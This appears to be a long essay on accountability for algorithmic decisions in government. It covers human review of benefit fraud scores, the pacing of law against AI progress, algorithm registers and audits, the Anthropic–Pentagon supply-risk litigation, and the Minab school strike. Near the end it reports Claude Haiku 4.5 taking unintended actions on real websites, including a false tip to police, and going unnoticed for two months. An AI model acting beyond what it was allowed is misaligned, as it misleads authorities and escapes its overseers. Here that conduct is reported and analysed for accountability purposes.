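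The Australian officers had time to review their cases, and an agency can calculate how much time its own reviewers need. If an official needs 20 minutes to read a flagged file, the 5,850 files in the example take 1,950 hours, somewhat more than one person's working year. An agency that screens 100,000 claimants can hire enough staff for that. At the same pace, checking Robodebt's 20,000 notices a week would have taken nearly 180 full-time officials. An agency that employs only five for that work has decided in advance to leave most of the files unread. Giving reviewers enough time is even harder when decisions must be made in minutes or seconds, as may happen when they approve military targets.

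Reviewers also need information from outside the system. If a false record raised a claimant's score, an official who sees only that record and the score will probably agree with the score. A payslip or a call to the employer gives her some basis for disagreeing. Agencies could also have officials write down their own view of a sample of files before seeing the scores, to find out how much the scores influence them.

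A reviewer needs the authority to reject a system's recommendation in practice as well as in the job description. An official may have the legal power to release a payment but need a manager's approval and a page of written reasons to do so, while stopping the payment takes one click. If the agency has also promised the finance ministry a certain sum in savings, she will soon learn that her managers prefer her to stop payments.

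Finally, someone has to measure how often reviewers overturn the system and compare the result with how often it is wrong. Suppose officials release 2% of the flagged payments, or 117 people's money. At least 4,833 honest claimants are then still waiting, and the review is a formality. The same 2% would be reassuring for a system that is wrong about one case in 50, if the reviewers were overturning the right cases. To check, an agency could add files with known errors to the queue and count how many the officials catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray displays.

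This reply to Green concedes a good deal to him. Nobody can know that these conditions hold without collecting evidence, and he wants agencies to produce evidence before they rely on human oversight. The two sides differ in what they expect agencies to find. There is reason for some optimism about a few thousand files with checkable facts, such as whether someone earned money in a particular fortnight. It is much harder to be optimistic about predictions, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, because the reviewer cannot look up the answer either.

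### A name or only a signature

Who should answer for errors is a separate question from whether a reviewer catches them. Engin, Gordon and colleagues argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) that even if machines judge better than people, accountability needs someone who can be sanctioned, removed or overruled. They also warn that a reviewer who lacks the capacity or authority to contest a result "satisfies the form of accountability without its substance".

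Being open to sanction is too weak a test of accountability by itself, because junior officials are the easiest to punish. Naming a junior official as the reviewer adds accountability if she examined the facts, could have decided otherwise and can explain to a tribunal why she did not. She can then answer for that one decision. Whoever set the threshold must answer for it, and the minister must answer for using the score at all, so the record should name them as responsible for those choices.

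A reviewer who had two minutes, saw only the score and could not refuse to approve the decision did not meaningfully review it. The claimant may then be worse off than if the agency had openly automated the decision, because the agency can argue that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and a court or parliament investigating what went wrong will begin by questioning someone who cannot explain it.

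## Can legislatures and auditors keep up?

An agency has little reason to test its own reviewers and publish the results unless someone can force it to. In a democracy, that is usually the legislature, with help from an audit office that checks how departments spend public money. Both work slowly, whereas a vendor can replace the model behind a fraud score in an afternoon. A major bill can take years, and an audit describes a system as it was when the auditors visited.

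### Too early to know, too late to change

Technology changes faster than the laws and bodies meant to govern it, which scholars call the pacing problem. Faster lawmaking would only partly solve it because of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

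Before an agency starts using a fraud score, nobody there knows which honest claimants it will flag. Five years later they know, but the score is hard to withdraw because the clerks who used to check claims by hand have left and the finance ministry has already budgeted for the savings, as Australia's government did with Robodebt.

Governments have more control over their own use of algorithms than over most technologies, because they choose whether to buy the software. An agency can test a scoring system on a few thousand claims while clerks handle the rest, publish the errors, and let the scheme end on a fixed date unless parliament renews it. Such trials only help if someone collects the results. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the UK parliament's Public Accounts Committee, noted that 70% of the 87 public bodies in an official survey were piloting or planning AI. The committee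 found no systematic way of gathering and sharing lessons from those pilots.

### Software in months, law in years

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. Three years at that rate would bring ten doublings, which would lengthen the horizon about a thousand times, from an hour of work to about six months of work.

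The EU's AI Act has moved at a different speed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, gives the law's current timetable as follows.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| The EU publishes the final text | July 2024 | 39 |
| Bans on some practices begin to apply | February 2025 | 46 |
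| Most rules apply, originally including those for high-risk uses | August 2026 | 64 |
| New date for high-risk uses, such as deciding on benefits | December 2027 | 80 |
| New date for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028 | 88 |

The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. The amendment postponed the rules for benefits software by 16 months, long enough for more than four doublings at METR's rate. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that legislators gave themselves more time without fixing that problem.

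Even when legislation moves slowly, lawmakers can respond to new developments that emerge before the final vote, as they did with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's proposal sorted systems by the risk of their use and had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different jobs. Parliament and the member governments added one before the Act passed.

METR's figure also needs careful interpretation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated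 the trend with different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on METR's tests, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimated length was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. No benefits office could use a program that failed on half of its claims, so the lower figures are more relevant to government.

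Government departments are even further behind. Only 37% of public bodies had deployed any AI, according to a survey published in March 2024 and used by the Public Accounts Committee. The UK's technology department estimated that 28% of central government systems in 2024 were legacy systems, which are typically too old to update or no longer have a supplier to support them. A parliament that wants to oversee benefits software has to keep up with the slow pace at which departments buy it.

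This gives legislators more time than the 3.6-month figure suggests, but that extra time may shrink. The committee noted that the technology market is moving from one-off purchases to subscriptions. A department that subscribes to its software may receive a new model without signing a new contract or telling anyone outside the department.

### Counting the systems

Legislators cannot question a minister about a system they have never heard of, so several governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. The UK introduced its version, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in November 2021. Public bodies fill in a template describing what a tool does and how it affects decisions, and the government publishes the completed records online.

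For several years, outsiders kept a better record of the government's automated tools than the government did. *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023), from the Public Law Project, listed 41 tools in February 2023 and 55 by that October. The official register still held only six records in May 2024. The two registers had different rules for inclusion, but the government was better placed to find its own software.

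The standard became mandatory across central government in 2024, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By January 2025 there were 33 records, and the Public Accounts Committee challenged the technology department over the low number. Computer Weekly reported similar criticism from others, who noted that the government had hundreds of AI-related contracts. The total reached 59 by May 2025 and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a blog post on the OECD's AI website. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* counts 136 records from 73 public bodies.

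The increase followed the committee's questions, but it also followed the mandate and a campaign to help public bodies write records, so it cannot be attributed to the committee alone. The voluntary standard on its own produced six records in two and a half years.

The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published a record on the register for every tool within the standard's scope that they had identified by March of that year. Its description of the result as "a full picture" of central government is too generous, because the target left out arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) and any tool a department adopted after March or had failed to notice.

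### What auditors found when they asked

A register shows only what agencies have chosen or remembered to publish. An auditor can ask each agency what it uses and compare the answers with the register. The Netherlands Court of Audit did this for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). It found 433 AI systems at 70 organisations. About 5% of the systems appeared in the Dutch public algorithm register, where publication was still voluntary. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

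The same court had examined nine algorithms in depth two years earlier, in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Three met all of its basic requirements. The other six had problems that included weak control over the algorithm's performance, possible bias and poor protection against unauthorised access. The sample was small and not random. But unlike a register entry written by the agency itself, this kind of audit can establish whether the agency controls its software.

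In the United States, Congress has required most federal agencies since 2022 to list their uses of AI every year. Its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checked the early lists in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Twenty of the 23 agencies it examined reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of those 20 provided comprehensive information, and the other 15 lists had gaps or errors. In July 2025, the GAO reported that the uses listed by 11 agencies had almost doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. By then, the 2024 lists were more than six months old.

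Both audit offices found serious gaps, but neither could order an agency to fill them. An audit office publishes findings and recommendations, and the legislature then has to keep asking whether agencies have acted on them. In the UK, this process has taken years. The National Audit Office reported on government AI in March 2024, and the Public Accounts Committee published its recommendations a year later. In May 2026 the head of the technology department wrote that work on five of the committee's recommendations would be late because of limited resources and a reorganisation. A framework for buying AI was delayed from January to September 2026, and a plan to put senior digital staff on departments' boards was delayed to December, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). If the department meets its new dates, almost three years will have passed between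 the audit and the last of these changes.

The committee got dates, reasons and a named official who had to give them, which is accountability in Bovens's sense. The pace would be tolerable for a building programme, but it would have been too slow to protect people who received a Robodebt letter.

### What Canada's visa applicants could not find

Canada publishes more about its systems than most countries do. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's first government-wide register, released in November 2025, covers over 400 AI systems in more than 40 federal institutions. Departments that automate administrative decisions must also complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire on matters such as sensitive personal data, legal effects on people and human oversight. Each answer carries a weight, and the total puts the system at one of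 four levels, which determines the safeguards it needs.

Canada's immigration department has completed an assessment of software that sorts visitor visa applications by risk. The sorting influences the order in which the department processes applications and how it handles them afterwards. The department made a good disclosure by the standards of any register, publishing both the assessment and a review by the National Research Council, a separate government body.

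*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The documents stressed transparency, safeguards and limited effects, but applicants could not learn from them how the department judged a case like theirs. Applicants compared their nationalities, paperwork and waiting times and built theories about what the department wanted. Some of those theories were probably wrong, and people may have acted on them.

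The researchers found two further mismatches. The assessment described a uniform procedure, but applicants' experiences depended on their country of origin and how easily its citizens can travel. It also gave too little weight to delays. An applicant still waiting for a decision may miss the wedding or university term they applied to attend, and a questionnaire about the effects of decisions can easily leave out the effects of delay.

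People who post on Reddit are not a random sample of applicants, and those with bad experiences may post more. Posters also could not tell what had caused a delay or refusal. The department also uses Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that condenses long files into short summaries, and lawyers have blamed it for refusals so generic that they seemed unrelated to the evidence. The department says Chinook is not AI and does not make decisions. The study is therefore evidence of how disclosure looks to people outside the department, but it cannot establish whether the triage software treats anyone unfairly.

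Publishing the assessment was still worthwhile because it gave legislators and researchers something to examine. But foreign applicants are subject to decisions made at the end of the chain of delegation, and they cannot vote in the Canadian elections that begin it. A member of parliament therefore has little to lose by ignoring them unless a relative or employer in the constituency complains.

### Who reads the documents?

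Impact assessments and audits need readers who understand them. Governments are short of such people, and legislatures and audit offices have to recruit from the same pool. In the survey used by the Public Accounts Committee, 70% of public bodies said difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills was a barrier to using AI. About half the posts in the civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns went unfilled in 2024. Technical architects, who plan how large computer systems fit together, earned 35% less in the public sector than in private companies, a gap of about £30,000 a year.

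The US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain scientific and technical subjects to members of both parties. The office produced about 750 reports, which usually laid out the options and left the choice to Congress. A new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995 as part of a wider round of cuts. Critics said its reports took too long and other bodies could do the same work. The Government Accountability Office has since taken on part of the job and created a dedicated science and technology team in 2019.

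An office like this could tell a committee whether a vendor's test of its fraud score means anything. Reports that took a year or two could not have kept pace with AI, so the office would be more useful if it had staff whom members could call on the morning of a hearing.

Some legislators already use AI. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written the text. AI models can also help overseers review documents, for example by comparing hundreds of register entries and picking out those that mention benefits but give no error rate. This would partly make up for a small staff, but it would not supply facts that the agency left out. A committee that relies on a vendor's model to examine the same vendor's product also has a conflict of interest.

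Lack of technical expertise is also a smaller obstacle to oversight than it might appear. The UK committee's most productive question was how many records departments had published, which anyone could have asked. Asking Australian officials whether their lawyers approved of averaging required no knowledge of machine learning either. Technical staff matter most when someone has to decide whether to believe a number that a minister gives in response to such a question.

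### What Congress did with its time

The most prominent AI law Congress passed in 2025, the Take It Down Act, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It does not deal with decisions by public agencies.

Congress spent more effort on whether states should regulate AI than on regulating it itself. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not comply with 50 different sets of rules. Opponents replied that there was no federal law to replace the suspended state laws. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to one, and another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws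 in court.

Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI have come mostly from the White House budget office. In March 2024, under President Biden, the office told agencies that by that December they had to adopt minimum safeguards for AI systems affecting people's rights or safety, or stop using those systems. It replaced those instructions in April 2025, under President Trump. The new version kept a list of safeguards for high-impact uses and gave agencies another year to comply.

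These instructions had the advantage of appearing far more quickly than a statute could have. But the executive branch wrote them for itself and could postpone them without asking Congress. Both versions also let an agency's own chief AI officer waive the safeguards for a particular system. Congress could have put the minimum requirements into law and left the details to the budget office.

### Can the law set general duties and leave the rest?

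Many lawyers think the pacing problem is based on a misunderstanding of legislation, because statutes do not need to describe technology. A law can require agencies to give reasons, check for errors and allow appeals, whatever tools they use, and leave the technical detail to a regulator who can revise it every year.

Some old laws support this view. France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 requires the government to tell people when it has used an algorithm to automate an administrative decision about them. Those people can ask for records about the algorithm and appeal to a human, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*. These duties don't depend on the kind of software, so they apply to large AI models as well as to the simpler programs of 2016. The European rule against fully automated decisions first appeared in a 1995 directive, and judges could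 apply its successor to SCHUFA's credit scores in 2023 without a new statute.

The law clearly ruled out the averaging used in Robodebt and needed no updating, but for years no institution with the power to stop the scheme enforced it.

When a law sets general duties, courts and standards bodies have to work out the details, which can take years. The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR five years after the regulation began to apply, and until then nobody could be sure whether a credit score counted as a decision. The AI Act left much of its technical detail to two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. A developer that follows their standards may presume that its system complies with the law. In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. The organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first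 standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still unfinished.

The high-risk rules were postponed partly because the standards were missing. In this case the legislature had finished its work, and the delay came from the bodies it had delegated to, CEN and CENELEC. These are private organisations whose committees draw heavily on experts from industry. Voters have little influence over them, so delegating to them further weakens voters' control over the rules.

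A regulator may also be unable to check whether anyone is obeying its rules. Engin and colleagues point out that it can order a company to make a system transparent and still lack the tools and skills to tell whether the system is. They criticise the AI Act's approach because it matches duties to the level of risk, regardless of whether regulators can enforce them.

Delegation has worked better in American medicine. By early 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and Rost rates its accountability as strong. Manufacturers must submit evidence before they sell a device, the FDA publishes summaries of its decisions and can order recalls, and a public database collects reports of harm. For products that change, the FDA lets manufacturers submit a plan describing the updates they expect to make and how they will test them. Updates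 within an approved plan need no new application.

A benefits agency could put the same arrangement into a contract. The vendor could retrain the fraud score on recent cases every quarter, as long as it passed an agreed test, but would need permission to add a new source of data. But the FDA had decades of practice, expert reviewers and legal authority before AI arrived, and most benefits agencies have no comparable regulator. Rost also notes that the FDA had not yet authorised any device based on generative AI, the type of model behind chatbots, so its methods were still untested on the hardest case.

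The reply therefore works for statutes, since a well-written duty to give reasons can last for decades. But whichever body fills in the detail still has to keep pace, and for that it needs money, staff, and deadlines with consequences for missing them.

### What has to be fast

Suppose the unemployment agency scores 2,000 claims a week, with the same error rates as in the earlier example. The score flags about 117 people each week, of whom 99 are honest. Then an update from the vendor raises the share of honest people flagged from 5% to 15%. The weekly total rises to about 315, and 198 more honest people have their payments stopped each week.

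The fault could last for a year and affect more than 10,000 people if an annual audit is the only check. If somebody looks at the number of flags every Monday, it might last two weeks and affect about 400. The Monday check needs no access to the model and no technical training. An automatic alert could replace it, as long as the alert also went to someone outside the agency who would not be embarrassed by the fault.

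Some faults would not show up in the total. An update might flag fewer people in one group and more in another, or lead to payments to people who do not qualify. To find such faults, officials need to investigate a sample of cases properly each week and collect claimants' complaints in one place so that somebody can see a pattern. Rost found that American courts have no systematic way of reporting errors in sentencing tools such as COMPAS, and that no body monitors these tools across the states.

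Detecting a fault does little good if the system keeps running while people argue about it. Audit offices generally cannot suspend a system, and the case against SyRI took about two years to reach a judgment. Parliament could write the conditions for suspension into the law. For instance, if a system produced 50% more flags than in testing, the agency would have to keep paying everyone until it had explained the increase to an outside body.

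In the example, a suspension would also let about 18 cheats a week receive money that the score would have stopped, and the agency might never recover all of it. But 297 honest people would be paid on time. The balance would be different for software that selects which reports of child abuse to investigate, because switching it off could leave a child in danger. In that case, the law should require staff to take over immediately and require the agency to show beforehand that they can.

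Parliament can take its time over the larger choices, such as whether the state should score claimants at all, how many honest people it may inconvenience to catch one cheat, and what reasons it owes claimants. These are disputes about values, so a new model does not make them obsolete. A year of hearings might improve the answers, provided that nobody loses an income in the meantime.

Keeping people ready to take over is the hardest part to protect. At 20 minutes a claim, checking 2,000 claims a week by hand would take about 18 full-time officials. Most weeks they would have other work, and a finance ministry that paid for the software to save on their salaries will eventually question why they are still employed.

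## What changes when the operator is a large company or a security agency?

A weekly count of wrongly stopped payments helps parliament oversee an unemployment agency because it can demand the figures and question the minister about them. A company that ranks job applicants or online sellers has no minister to question, and a security agency's minister can refuse to answer on the grounds that the information is secret.

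The chain of delegation therefore breaks in a different place for each. A company's managers answer to shareholders and customers, so its power over people does not come from voters. A security agency gets its authority from voters, through legislators and ministers, but its account of how it uses that authority may never reach the legislature. An agency that buys its software from a company can have both problems, as happened in the United States in 2026.

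### Rules that nobody voted for

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) calls the network of social relations that software mediates the Algorithmic City. It includes social media, online marketplaces, search engines and chatbots, which connect people and influence, moment by moment, who reaches whom and what they can do to each other. Software that only advises a judge or a benefits office is not part of it, because it does not carry communication between people.

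Such software gives power to whoever designs or runs it. Suppose a woman sells furniture through an online marketplace, and the company changes the formula that ranks its search results. Her tables drop from the first page to the tenth, and she loses most of her income. She may be as badly off as the man whose benefit stopped, but no legislature approved the formula, and the company owes her only what its terms and the general law require.

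Companies can also make rules that nobody can break. Meta prevented the avatars that represent users in its virtual world from getting close enough to grope one another, rather than just telling users not to do it. Lazar sees training chatbots to refuse certain requests as another case of removing an option instead of forbidding it. Someone who breaks an ordinary law can argue in court that the law was wrong or did not apply to her, but she gets no such hearing when software stops her from acting.

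Many of these rules are welcome, including Meta's, and Lazar does not want to abolish the power to make them. A well-run company could meet two of his standards for power, good ends and legitimate procedures. Proper authority is harder to meet, because users authorised the company to govern them only by accepting its terms. That consent is weak when everyone they need to reach is on the same platform, as with the furniture seller, whose buyers would stay if she left the marketplace.

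Job applicants have no say in the software that screens them, because the employer chooses it. Cofone and Strandburg recall that Amazon's own tests showed that its CV-screening program systematically disadvantaged women. They argue that private decision-makers can also be agents of the public, to varying degrees, so a company should not decide for itself what to disclose. The argument is convincing for a credit-scoring firm, whose judgement people can hardly avoid, but much less so for a shop that recommends clothes.

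### Software that a government cannot easily replace

A government may come to depend on the large companies that supply its models, even if its contracts let them keep the models' workings a trade secret.

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had better terms than that for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California explains that the department and cloud-computing companies tested each new version before approving it. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests.

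The department still found Claude hard to give up. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately and the Treasury removed it within about a week, but the military had up to six months, and some of its contractors had built Claude into their own products. By April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

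Testing each version does not end a department's dependence on AI developers either. Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which may behave differently. A department that wants to keep up with its adversaries must keep accepting new models from some developer.

### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for the Defense Department to allow uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations. It kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting the software kill without a person making the decision.

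In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, the department would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Hegseth said it might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. The California court later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

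Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump announced the ban on social media, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later Hegseth wrote that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, described Anthropic as a hostile party. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying he thought they were "very close".

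Anthropic's limits were only written rules. According to the undisputed evidence in California, it could not see what the department asked Claude to do, or alter or shut down a deployed model. The department's case therefore came to depend on future versions, which Anthropic might train to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. In Lazar's terms, the department feared that Anthropic would move from setting rules the department could break to removing its options.

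### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. The first, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August the California court ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. It also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on a lack of trust. The court added that the department was free to choose another vendor.

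The second law, from 2018, is broader. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law to cover manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform authorised national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and warned that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

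At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Critics usually raise opacity to protect people from a government that uses a model, but here it helped the government against the model's maker. Nobody can fully explain any large AI model, and every developer trains new versions, so the same reasoning could justify excluding any developer. Anthropic similarly complained in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The majority could answer that its concern was narrower than opacity, because Anthropic had named two tasks it would not support.

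The California ruling has set aside one designation but the other stands, so for now the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. The full court will probably agree to a rehearing, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Both lawsuits concern how the government may treat a supplier, so neither will settle which military uses of AI should be off limits.

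### Who should set such limits?

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its model fails. It had tested Claude, judged that the model could not be trusted to kill without supervision, and said so openly before anyone signed. A manufacturer does much the same when it refuses to certify an aircraft engine for a use it considers unsafe. The department was still free to buy from someone else.

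That freedom also makes a company's limits weak. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised these concerns, so Anthropic could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons but not other companies' AI. No one elected Amodei, and a future board could easily drop both prohibitions.

The case for the executive rests on the chain of delegation. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people". Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks it cannot both become part of military systems and keep a veto over lawful operations. Michael, for example, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit,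 an arrangement few voters would want if missiles were minutes away.

The department also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael took them as a sign that the company might cut off its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use. A commander could still reasonably want more certainty that the software would remain available.

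However, the people can hold an official accountable only if they can find out what he did. The phrase "all lawful uses" may do little to limit a secret programme, where the executive's own lawyers could be the only people who decide what is lawful. It also permits anything the law does not prohibit. If Amodei is right that surveillance law did not anticipate AI, the contract would allow practices that Congress has never considered.

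This is the best reason for Congress to set the limits itself. A statute would bind every vendor and every later administration, and members would have to vote on it in public. The objections are that Congress is slow, that AI companies spend money to influence who gets elected to it, and that Congress depends on the executive for information. The 2010 law required Hegseth to notify congressional committees of the designation and the reasons for it. He sent them letters, but the letters did not say what milder measures he had considered, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

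Congress has the strongest claim to decide whether the state may use AI to watch its citizens or to kill without a person's decision, because that is a question of values. Until Congress acts, a company can defensibly refuse to supply AI for these uses if it says so before signing a contract, since the government can buy from another supplier. A company that agreed to the contract and then trained its model to refuse would be much harder to defend. The executive branch can switch suppliers without having the power to ruin the company that refused.

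### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump banned Claude. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI military targeting system from the data company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one target every minute and a half. Checking each for 20 minutes, the time assumed earlier for reading a benefit file, would have required 14 officers on duty around the clock. A large military could find that many, so the number of targets alone does not excuse skipping the check.

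On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Newsweek reports that about 120 children were killed, while *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war and says people made the final decisions.

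Much of what the public knows about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which cites officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary, the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Trump publicly blamed Iran, but *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French account of the same investigation, adds that some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

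Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The denial and the reported findings could both be true. If the military's records still showed the site as a target, the software could work as designed and still recommend a school. Responsibility would then lie with whoever supplied the old images and whoever accepted the recommendation without looking for newer ones.

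Nobody outside the government can yet tell whether that is what happened. Claude's role is also unknown, although Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, it had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). If Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, it cannot explain a strike afterwards or tell whether the military has kept to the company's two limits.

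The department began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. It also delayed an intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

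Congress is a forum in Bovens's sense and has more power than most, since it can summon officials and withhold money. But it needs a majority willing to use those powers against the executive, and a letter of complaint from a minority of members does not compel an answer. Oversight inside the Pentagon was also weak. According to Bot Mutiny, the Government Accountability Office found that the department's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that the department had filled only three of its ten responsible-AI posts by the month of the strike.

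Some of the secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learned how Maven ranks targets could hide them. But once missiles have hit a school, an enemy would probably gain little from learning the date of the satellite image or how many people looked at it before the strike. Where even those facts are sensitive, a committee can hear them behind closed doors. The public would still have to trust the committee's members, but voters can remove them.

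### How well do companies oversee themselves?

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

In October the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed this and other cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

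Anthropic did better on the first of Bovens's three conditions than many public agencies do. It published an account of its own failure, whereas Australian officials misled their Ombudsman. But it could not inform the police until it noticed the problem, and it was unaware for two months of what its own model had sent to the authorities, which is a long time. The second condition, that a forum can question the actor, was less well met. The police could complain, but a city police force is not set up to examine how an AI company runs its tests. The consequences, the third condition, were also limited. Anthropic suffered some bad publicity, but it chose the main remedy itself and could presumably restore internet access without asking anybody.

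Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside assessors into their companies in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) set out the terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six staff of METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which test or study AI models |
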